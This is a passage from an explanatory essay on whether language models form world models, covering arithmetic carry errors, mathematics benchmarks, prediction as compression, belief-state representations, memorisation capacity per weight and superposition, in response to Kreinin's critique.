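Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the ones to 11. The potential Φ at the hundreds place is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the first digit of the answer, 651, is 5 + 1 = 6.

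A small error in the model's estimate of Φ leaves the answer correct when Φ is 1.51, but when Φ is 1.99, a small upward error turns a carry of 1 into a carry of 2 and makes the digit one too high. Wen and colleagues found that mistakes concentrate near these boundaries, which explains why so many wrong digits are off by exactly one. A probe could often recover the correct digit from the activations even when the model wrote a wrong one. They corrected many errors by checking the column sum and the carry potential against each other. *Close enough?* (2026) also cites work by Štefánik and colleagues in which arithmetic accuracy depended on how closely the model's representation of the answer followed the ideal waves.

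This explains how a model can have real structure for numbers and still be unsound. The network that adds modulo 113 has finitely many sums to compute, and the correct answer can score well above the alternatives in all of them. In ordinary addition, longer numbers can bring the carry potential arbitrarily close to a boundary, for example through a long run of nines. Any fixed amount of noise will then cause some errors, which the schoolbook rule would not make.

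### Competition and research mathematics

Language models that make such mistakes in long sums have still succeeded at far harder mathematics. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each claimed 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its own, so only Google DeepMind's result was officially confirmed when it was announced.

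Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark contains research-level mathematics problems with definite answers that a program can check. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its original 50 problems, according to the technology site QbitAI's September 2026 report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026 with 43 problems in the tier. QbitAI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September 2026 and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

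The two percentages come from different sets of problems, and errors in the benchmark may have caused some of the early failures. But correcting 42% of the problems could not by itself explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100% unless the remaining problems were also easier. The test also checks only the final answer, so it cannot show whether the model could have proved that answer or found it partly by informed guessing.

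In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web reported that they include results about the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture, two central subjects of modern mathematics. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules.

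A Lean proof that passes this check is very strong evidence that the formal statement is true, and anyone with the files can repeat the check without trusting OpenAI. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new and valuable. Mathematicians have to check the manuscripts without Lean proofs by reading them, and OpenAI warns that these could contain errors, so the 722 manuscripts can't all be counted as confirmed discoveries.

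### From solved problems to a model of mathematics

libraryofbabel, Kreinin's critic on Hacker News, argued that the Olympiad questions were new, so a model could not have answered them without a decent working model of mathematics. Another reader replied that new questions may still resemble old ones, or combine several problems from the training data.

That reply is somewhat persuasive for a contest with well-known types of problem. It is less so for FrontierMath and a set of research results, though familiar techniques can still solve unfamiliar problems. But mathematicians also spend much of their work combining known techniques in new ways. A model that can choose the right techniques and combine them correctly has learned more than the wording of proofs.

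A system whose proof steps are each valid 99% of the time would get only about 13% of 200-step proofs entirely right, by the same calculation as for illegal moves in chess. A system that often produces valid long proofs must make very few errors or else detect and repair them. It may do the repairs in writing or with a checker such as Lean, and may also make many attempts and keep the best. As with chess, success then shows what the whole system can do, but not how accurately the network's activations represent mathematics.

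Someone who understands a problem should still solve it when its wording or numbers change. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, changed the numbers in school word problems, and the models' accuracy fell. Adding a sentence that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem about picking kiwis, some models subtracted five because the text mentioned that five were smaller than average. These models had learned, at least in part, which operations usually go with which phrases. The models tested are two years older than the one that saturated FrontierMath, so the study cannot show how the latest models would do.

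Feucht and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. The model correctly answered 92% of questions about weekdays within a single week, but could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, although the two tasks have the same structure. Most of its errors with months, weekdays and hours came when the answer had to pass the end of the cycle. Even when it gave the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum. When asked which month comes twenty months after October, for example, its activations contained 30 (10 + 20), but it failed to convert that number back to the right month. The model could do the addition, but it lacked a general rule for cycles that it could apply everywhere.

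Kreinin's own mathematical example is much simpler. In *LLMs aren't world models*, he describes asking chatbots to prove that 2 + 2 = 4. Earlier ones listed properties of 2 and 4 and announced the conclusion. Later ones mentioned the Peano axioms, a standard foundation for arithmetic, and added what he considered garbage about set theory. He was still waiting for the short proof he would expect from anyone who understood the question:

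2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4

Every step is a definition except the second, which moves the brackets and so uses the associative law of addition. The Peano version does much the same thing in different notation. There, S(n) means the number after n, and addition is defined so that a + S(b) = S(a + b). Then 2 + 2 becomes S(S(2)), which is 4. Kreinin grants that the chatbots' version probably counts as a proof, so he is mostly complaining that it is long-winded and includes irrelevant material. Those are real faults in an explanation, but neither they nor Claude's false account of carrying the 1 show that a model cannot do arithmetic.

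He made a better point in reply to his critic, which was that a failure can disprove a theory of how a success came about, even though it cannot disprove the success itself. He also predicted that unusual questions would show that the models had learned something other than mathematics, though he said he was not the person to write them. The failures on altered problems support him about the older models, and rule out the theory that those models simply understood arithmetic as a person does. The Olympiad proofs and the checked manuscripts rule out the theory that such systems can only repeat familiar text.

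The most direct study of the question, *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* by Kvinge, Coda and colleagues, examined how models represent operations such as a + b and a × b, instead of the answers they give. It tested whether the activations reflect the geometry of the numbers, simple properties such as divisibility, and the algebraic laws that the operation obeys. The models stored a good deal of this information, including which numbers divide a and b in a product, and some representations matched a known structure, such as a patch of the plane. But the representations tended to be local and not robust.

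This is evidence against a single, mathematician-like model of arithmetic in the networks they tested. It does not rule out accurate calculation by other means, since the researchers had to decide in advance which structures to look for, and Othello-GPT's representation of the board seemed non-linear until someone tried different labels. A patchwork of local representations would also fit a model that can add weekdays but cannot calculate modulo 7. The systems that write research proofs may have replaced this patchwork with something more general, or they may have learned to work around its gaps by checking their steps. Settling this would take similar experiments on their activations.

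## Why would predicting text produce a world model, and why only a partial one?

In *LLMs aren't world models*, Kreinin claims that tracking the pieces would help a network only "very marginally". Training scores predictions in bits, so we can roughly estimate how much it would help.

### Prediction and compression

The training score −log₂ p is also the number of bits needed to record a token using a code built from the network's predictions. More likely tokens get shorter codes.

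Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, achieves this almost exactly. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual token, divides that part among the possible tokens that could come next, and repeats this until the text ends. The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities, P. The program then writes a binary fraction that identifies this interval. Each binary digit halves the range of possible numbers, so an interval of width P takes about −log₂ P digits, and never more than two extra. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the code length of a text is about the sum of its tokens' scores.

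Suppose passengers at an unlocked turnstile push three times out of four and insert another coin the rest of the time. A predictor that tracks whether the turnstile is locked encodes the log "coin, push, coin, coin" as follows, assigning the lower part of each interval to "coin".

| Token | State before it | Probability | Interval that remains | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin | locked | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
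| push | unlocked | 3/4 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.415 |
| coin | locked | 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 0 |
| coin | unlocked | 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.4375 | 2 |

The total is 2.415 bits. The digits 010 stand for the numbers from 0.25 to 0.375, which all lie inside the final interval, so three digits are enough. A receiver with the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the log. A predictor that ignores the lock and gives each token a probability of 1/2 needs four digits.

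The average code length over all the texts that a source produces is the cross-entropy:

H(ρ, ρ̂) = E[−Σ log₂ ρ̂(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)]

Here ρ gives the true probabilities of the source, ρ̂ gives the predictor's, and E is the average over texts drawn from ρ. The cross-entropy is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. For turnstile logs of ten tokens, the cross-entropy is 4.4 bits for the predictor that tracks the lock and 10 bits for the one that ignores it. Developers train language models to minimise this quantity, which also trains the models to compress text.

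Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with real models in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it also compressed patches of photographs to 48.0%, compared with 58.5% for the specialised image format PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the specialised audio format FLAC.

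These figures leave out the model itself, which the receiver needs to decompress the data. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and including it raises the result for Wikipedia from 8.3% to 14,008.3%. A network with 3.2 million weights, trained on a tenth of the same Wikipedia text, reached 17.7% with its own size included. This beat gzip, but the same network more than doubled the size of the photographs.

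Good compression does not prove that a program has a world model. gzip compresses Wikipedia to a third of its size by finding repeated strings. To do better, a predictor has to use other regularities, which could be grammar, common phrases or facts about the world. The equivalence of prediction and compression shows only that a correct model of the source would improve compression.

### When a rule is shorter than a table

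A fair comparison of two explanations has to count the length of each explanation as well as the data it leaves unexplained. Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give its usual two-part form:

L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ]

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the model H, and the second term is the code length of the data x under that model. For the turnstile, one model is the rule for the lock. Another is a table that lists every valid history and uses one bit for each to record whether a push may follow. Both make the same predictions, so they differ only in L(H). If we assume the rule takes 200 bits as a short program, which model is shorter depends on how long the logs are.

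| Tokens per log | Rule | Table of every history |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 bits | 143 bits |
| 11 | 200 bits | 232 bits |
| 20 | 200 bits | 17,710 bits |
| 30 | 200 bits | 2,178,308 bits |

The table is shorter than the rule for logs of up to ten tokens, and the rule is shorter for longer logs. For logs of twenty tokens, the rule saves an average of 11 bits per log compared with writing down every token at one bit each, so it takes 19 logs to offset the 200 bits needed to state the rule. The table would take more than 1,600 logs to offset its own length. With fewer than 19 logs, the plain list of tokens is the shortest of the three descriptions. Compression therefore favours a model of the source only when the data are plentiful and varied.

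Ordinary training does not count the bits needed to send a network's weights, so this argument does not apply to it directly. But Delétang and colleagues mention another method, prequential coding, which avoids sending the weights. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them on each token after encoding or decoding it. The code length is the sum of the scores that the tokens received when they were still new, plus the size of the training program. A network that learns the rule early gives a shorter code than one that memorises old logs, because most new logs differ from the old ones. When developers train on a text only once, the training scores are these same scores, so training does reward rules that carry over to new text.

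### The price of an illegal move

Suppose a chess predictor is perfect except that it puts a fraction ε of its probability on illegal moves. Every legal move then gets 1 − ε times its correct probability, and encoding each move takes an extra −log₂(1 − ε) bits.

| Probability on illegal moves | Extra cost per move |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.152 bits |
| 1% | 0.0145 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.0014 bits |

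A predictor gains less from further improvement as it gets better. Cutting the probability it gives to wrong moves from 50% to 10% saves almost 0.85 bits per move, whereas cutting it from 1% to zero saves 0.0145.

In a general-purpose model, chess is also a small part of the training text. If one token in 10,000 is a chess move, removing the last 1% of probability on illegal moves improves the average score by 0.00000145 bits per token. Chinchilla scores about 2.7 bits per token on Wikipedia, assuming a token is about four characters long, so the gain is less than a millionth of the total. Even a network that doesn't represent the board at all and puts half its probability on illegal moves could improve its average score by only 0.0001 bits per token by eliminating them. On this measure, Kreinin is right that the board helps very marginally.

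The total saving over all the training text leads to a different conclusion. On the same assumption, ten trillion tokens would include a billion chess moves, or about 12 million games, and removing the last 1% would save 14.5 million bits across them. A program that implements the rules of chess might take 100,000 bits, so the shortest description of the text would include the exact rules. The objective therefore favours an accurate board, but training may not find it. Training changes the weights in small steps, each based on a limited batch of text. A batch of four million tokens would contain about 400 chess moves, and removing the last 1% would save about 6 bits out of some 11 million. This signal is faint, though it would be easier to pick up if some weights mattered only for chess.

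Under this score, a network also loses far more by ruling out a legal move than by giving a little probability to illegal ones. If it gives a legal move a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/4, it loses 8 bits when a player makes that move, as much as it would lose over 550 moves by leaving 1% of its probability on illegal ones. A network that is unsure where a bishop stands therefore does best to give some probability to moves from each possible square, even though some of those moves must be illegal. This may be one reason networks that know a position fairly well still give illegal moves some probability.

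Vafa and colleagues' variant of Connect Four is an extreme case of this weak incentive. If players choose at random among the open columns, training barely rewards a model for tracking the board until a column fills up. In chess, the position restricts the next move on every turn, so the incentive is much stronger.

### Why rare skills come late

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory of the order in which networks learn. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate units, which they call quanta, such as a fact or a method for continuing a numbered list. A network learns the most useful units first. If the k-th unit helps with a fraction pₖ of predictions, then

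pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

and after the network has learned n units, the loss that it could still remove is proportional to n^−α. Michaud and colleagues also assume that the number of training steps needed to learn a unit is proportional to 1/pₖ. A skill that helps with one token in 10,000 would then take a thousand times as many steps as one that helps with one token in ten.

They tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each required a network to determine whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed the formula with α = 0.4, so some came up far more often than others. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of separate drops.

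The evidence from real language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models, the loss fell with the number of weights at a rate that implies an α of 0.083. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's confident and correct predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 by their estimate, while the theory predicts 1.08. The loss on most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes. The researchers explain this by supposing that most tokens depend on many units. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete units. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps.

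The general idea that networks learn frequent skills first does not depend on these details, and it also applies within chess. Knights move in nearly every game, but pawns are very rarely promoted to knights. A network can learn the common parts of the game long before the rare ones, and until it learns the rare ones its model is partial, even if it has the capacity for a complete one. The idea also fits the taxi networks that trained only on purposeful routes and failed after detours.

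It also gives a scale for judging Kreinin's "very marginally". With an α of 0.083, doubling the number of units a network has learned would reduce its removable loss by only about 6%. Almost every skill beyond the most common ones is marginal by this standard, including many that make large models useful. A small gain can therefore delay a skill without preventing the network from learning it.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

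A predictor may know exactly how a source works and still not know what state the source is in. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know where in the cycle the source is and has to work it out from the tokens. The best predictor keeps a belief, which is a list η of probabilities for the possible states. After each token x, it updates the belief by

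η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability that the source produces x and moves from one state to another, and 1 is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Read so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
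| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the predictions for the next token are the same, but the beliefs are different. If the next token is 0, the token after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A network that merged the two beliefs would predict the next token equally well but do worse on the one after it. This is why training on the next token alone can lead a network to keep information about the more distant future.

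Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such sources and looked for the beliefs in their activations. One source had three hidden states, and its possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 activations reproduced the fractal, but failed when they shuffled which belief went with which input. Another source produced two random bits and then their exclusive-or. The distances between its beliefs in the activations matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. No single layer contained all the information, so they had to combine the activations of every layer. They did not intervene on the beliefs, and the sources had at most five hidden states.

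*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to six general-purpose models. The researchers gave each model 20,000 letters from sources it had almost certainly never seen. Linear probes recovered the beliefs for 40 sources, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The models predicted about as well when interventions preserved the correct belief, and much worse when the researchers inserted an unrelated one. However, the researchers had chosen sources that the models could predict well. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically only as accurate as a predictor that looks at the last three to five letters, although its activations contained more information than that.

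More realistic text gives a similar but less exact result. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports on a network trained on text with a hidden variable that had eight possible values. A linear map could recover a belief about this variable from the activations, but it was a noisier version of the ideal belief.

In chess, the moves determine the position, so the ideal belief is a single board position. In ordinary text, a reader is often uncertain who is lying or what happened before the story began, so a good predictor has to keep several possibilities open. Shai and colleagues expect that the complete set of beliefs for board games or natural language would not fit into a network's activations, so any network that represents them must compress them. Their theory also describes the best possible predictor, so it does not require a network that is merely very good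 to represent every distinction.

### Observers with limited computing power

The two-part description ignores how long a model takes to run. A very short program might need centuries to produce a prediction, and a language model has only a fixed number of layers for each token. Finzi and colleagues therefore consider only programs that run within a time limit T:

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

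|P| is the length of a program in bits, X is the data, and P* is the program with the shortest two-part description. Finzi and colleagues call the length of P* the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure that an observer with this much computing power can extract. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer. The output of a good random number generator has almost no epiplexity, even though a short program produced it, because no fast program can find the pattern.

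Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. Their simpler estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. This area is small if the loss never falls, because the network has learned nothing, or if the loss reaches its final level at once, because there was little to learn. A long, steady decline gives a large area and means that the network has learned a lot of structure. Finzi and colleagues call this estimate crude. A more rigorous one usually gave values several times smaller but ranked datasets similarly.

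A time limit can make the best available model longer than the true rule. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of cells that changes step by step according to a simple rule, which produces patterns that travel and collide. A network that had to predict the final row directly appeared to learn more of these patterns as its training budget grew. A network that worked through the intermediate rows did worse on a small budget, but above a certain budget it suddenly did better with a much shorter description, probably because it had learned the rule itself.

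Othello-GPT may be a similar case. The rules of Othello are short, but the model's many local rules may be the best approximation that eight layers can run. If so, its world model is partial because it has too little time to compute, rather than too few weights. Finzi and colleagues did not test Othello, so this is a conjecture.

A limited observer may also have to learn things that the source never used, so predicting a text can take more understanding than producing it did. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to infer it from the clues.

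Finzi and colleagues' chess experiment bears most directly on Kreinin's claim. They trained networks on Lichess games in two formats, one giving the moves and then the final board, the other giving the board first. Working out the moves from the board is much harder than working out the board from the moves. With enough computing power, the board-first format led to a higher loss but also to higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the two networks did equally well at chess puzzles, but the board-first network was considerably better at judging which side had the advantage.

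Finzi and colleagues take this as a sign of a richer representation of the board. The evidence is indirect, since epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not what it is about, and they stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task. Still, the two cases used the same games and training objective, and differed only in the order of the text. How much a network learns about the board therefore depends partly on how people arrange its training data, so it is less accidental than Kreinin suggests.

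## Are the weights too few to hold an accurate model?

libraryofbabel argued that language models have imperfect world models partly because they "don't have enough weights to encode everything". Whether that is right depends on how much information the weights can hold and how much an accurate model needs. Researchers have measured how much the weights can hold, at least for simple facts. How much a model needs depends on what it is a model of.

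### How much a weight can store

A weight usually takes up 16 bits of memory, but not all of those bits store useful information. To find out how many do, researchers train networks on random data, which can't be compressed, and then measure how well the networks predict it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A program then wrote their biographies in varied English sentences. Specifying one of 200 cities takes log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and specifying all of a person's details except the name takes 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a network had stored by how far it reduced the number of bits needed to specify these details. If it gave the correct city a probability of 1/2, one bit was still needed, so the network had stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits.

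When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best networks stored slightly more than 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 presentations, the best stored about 1 bit per weight. At 2 bits per weight, ten million biographies would need about 260 million weights. Capacity per weight hardly depended on the network's depth, width or design. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 after training caused almost no loss of capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. The networks could also use the stored facts to answer questions. After further training on questions about half of the people, they could answer similar questions about the other half.

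In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained networks on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits and each string contained 704. They calculated how much a network had memorised by subtracting the strings' code length under the trained network from the total number of bits in the strings. As they added strings, this amount rose and then levelled off. A network with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, the content of 36,000 strings. Most networks stored roughly 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits of memory for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

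The difference between the two tasks probably explains part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits. When a network memorizes random strings, every token counts towards the total. A network trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and how to find a fact from a name, which takes up weights without adding to the count. The amount of training differed too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings each, enough to present each of 36,000 strings about 57,000 times. Quantization, the rounding of weights, does not explain the gap. Morris and colleagues write that Allen-Zhu and Li obtained the lower figure this way, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from prediction scores and tested rounding separately.

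The capacity of a weight varies between experiments. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 2.9 bits per weight for small networks that memorised a random number for each pair of numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits with random labels, in an experiment modelled on that of Morris and colleagues. The figure of 2 bits is therefore best treated as a rough middle value.

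A network with a trillion weights could hold 250 gigabytes at 2 bits per weight, or 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama 3 model from Meta that has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token, that is about 60 terabytes of plain text. (They put it at around 7 terabytes, but this would leave less than half a byte per token.) Compressed to the 2.7 bits per token that Chinchilla achieves on Wikipedia, the corpus would still take up about 5 terabytes. At 2 bits per weight, the trillion-weight network could hold about a twentieth of this. The Llama model could hold 2 gigabytes, or about one part in 2,500.

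Neither network could store the corpus word for word. But much of the compressed text only records a writer's choice among possible wordings, which a world model doesn't need. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion weights. This is a rough guess, and other estimates are much higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues, who estimated that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

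### Fewer bits, more errors

A network that is short of room does not have to drop whole facts, because it can also store them less accurately. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory founded by Claude Shannon, gives the fewest bits needed for a permitted rate of error. For a record of fair coin flips, the minimum is

R(D) = 1 − H(D), with H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

Here D is the share of flips that the record may get wrong, and R is the number of bits per flip. The record leaves out H(D), the information in the pattern of errors.

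| Flips recorded wrongly | Bits needed per flip |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% (pure guessing) | 0 |

Storing the results of fair coin flips without error takes at least 1 bit per flip, but allowing 10% of them to be wrong reduces the minimum to 0.53 bits. Dropping facts is less efficient, since storing 80% of the flips and guessing the rest also gets 10% wrong but uses 0.8 bits per flip.

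A simple code divides the flips into groups of three, stores only whether heads or tails was in the majority, and reads each group back as three heads or three tails. This uses a third of a bit per flip and gets a quarter of the flips wrong. Storing half of the flips and guessing the rest would produce as many errors but use half a bit per flip. Codes for longer groups can come closer to the minimum for this error rate, which is 0.19 bits per flip.

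Removing the last errors takes the most information. Cutting the error rate from 50% to 40% takes 0.03 bits per flip, while cutting it from 10% to zero takes 0.47. A network without enough room for everything may therefore do best by storing many slightly unreliable facts. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a similar lower bound on the information the weights must contain to reach a given prediction score on their biographies. In their experiments, networks that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per weight recalled the facts almost perfectly.

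### Superposition

Activations have limited room too. A layer with 1,000 dimensions can represent 1,000 features, such as "this text is in French", along directions at right angles to each other, so that no feature affects the reading of another. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in very small networks that compress a list of features x into fewer numbers h and then try to recover it:

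h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

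Readers can check the pentagon by hand. Suppose the five directions A to E have length 1, each 72° from the next. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of h and that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31, and replaces any negative result with zero.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is present: raw reading | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Only A is present: final reading | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
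| A and C are present: raw reading | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| A and C are present: final reading | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the subtraction removes the false signals for B and E. When A and C are both present, the network detects neither and wrongly detects B. This error is called interference. If each feature is present 10% of the time, two or more occur together in about 8% of inputs. If each is present 1% of the time, the figure is only 0.1%, so superposition causes little interference when features are rare.

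For an input with one feature present at full strength, Elhage and colleagues write the cost as

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The first sum is the cost of features that the network represents too weakly or not at all, and the second is the cost of interference. Directions that point away from each other add nothing to the second sum, because ReLU removes the negative reading. Without ReLU they would also have a cost, and a network would never gain by representing more features than it has dimensions.

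The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large layer could hold far more features than it has dimensions, with little overlap between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that sharing space this way suits rare features, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less. How much of this applies to language models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The evidence for superposition is better in the network trained on taxi rides, where Beckmann and colleagues traced illegal turns to overlapping vectors for intersections.

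Interference may also help explain why larger models predict better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied the amount of superposition in a similar toy network with m dimensions. With little superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features, and its loss came from the ones it left out. This resembles Michaud and colleagues' theory that networks learn skills in order of frequency. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, but in overlapping directions. The typical squared overlap between many directions in m dimensions is about 1/m. The loss fell at the same rate over a wide range of feature frequencies, so doubling the number of dimensions halved the loss.

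Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. After they subtracted a constant for text that no model could predict, the loss fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). The token vectors overlapped about as much as the theory predicts. Some overlap is unavoidable, since a model may have 50,000 tokens and only a few thousand dimensions.

If interference causes much of the remaining loss, libraryofbabel is right that compression makes models less accurate, and larger models should be less affected. But a matching exponent does not prove that interference is the cause. The toy network also has no transformer layers, so it represents features but does not calculate anything from earlier tokens, such as the current state of a chess board. Liu and colleagues expect this kind of calculation to add its own losses and to matter more in models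 above 70 billion weights.

### Facts and rules

Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so a million more people mean a million more birthdays to store. Millions of rare facts like these must fit in the same weights. But a compact program for the rules of chess takes up a few kilobytes however many games it checks. Even the more generous 100,000 bits assumed earlier would fill only 50,000 weights at 2 bits each, or 0.000005% of a trillion-weight network. Kreinin, who posts as yosefk, similarly wrote on Hacker News that near-perfect legality should take "few resources".

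An ideal compressor without room for everything would drop rarely mentioned facts before the rules of chess. Storing a fact saves at most its own length each time the text mentions it, so a fact that appears ten times saves at most ten bits for every bit stored. By the earlier estimate, the exact rules of chess would save 14.5 million bits over ten trillion tokens, or 145 bits for every bit stored. The compressor would therefore drop every fact mentioned fewer than 145 times before it gave up even the last 1% of accuracy on legal moves. Real training may still miss a rule that would save more bits than it takes to store, but that would be a failure of learning rather than a lack of room.

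Networks trained on a single game support this conclusion because their weights don't have to store information about other subjects. The chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity tested had 86 million weights each, enough to store about 1,700 copies of a 100,000-bit program, yet every network made illegal moves. A shortage of weights cannot by itself explain why a model moves a blocked piece, though it can explain why a model gets an obscure person's birthday wrong.

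A rule may take up more room in a network than in a program, because the network may need a separate copy for each square, but it would probably still fit. In Othello, a list of all 1,036 patterns that make a move legal would take about 66,000 bits, at 8 bits for each of up to eight squares. At 2 bits per weight, Othello-GPT's 25 million weights could hold about 750 such lists. The 2-bit figure comes from tests of recall, and using the patterns takes more weights than storing them, so the comparison shows only that storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. Playing well, as opposed to just legally, may depend on thousands of openings and typical positions, which are more like facts than rules, and a larger network could hold more of them.

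Crowded activations are a more plausible cause of illegal moves than a shortage of weights, but they are probably not the main cause. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 features, and the activations of Balogh and Jelasity's networks have 768 dimensions, so the pieces alone would fill the space if no features overlapped. Interference between overlapping features could make the represented board less accurate, as it does the taxi's position. But for the network trained on Lichess games, the board that the probe read was accurate enough to rule out most of the illegal moves. Interference could still be the main cause if it happens in earlier layers that the probe did not examine.

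### Too little compression?

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest almost the opposite problem, that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity, such as how to add, with several disconnected mechanisms where one would do. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing a person's hair colour in a generated image also changes the trees behind them. They compare such a network to badly organised software, with the same logic copied into many files with small differences. Their ideal is a "unified factored representation", with one mechanism for each regularity and no unwanted side effects.

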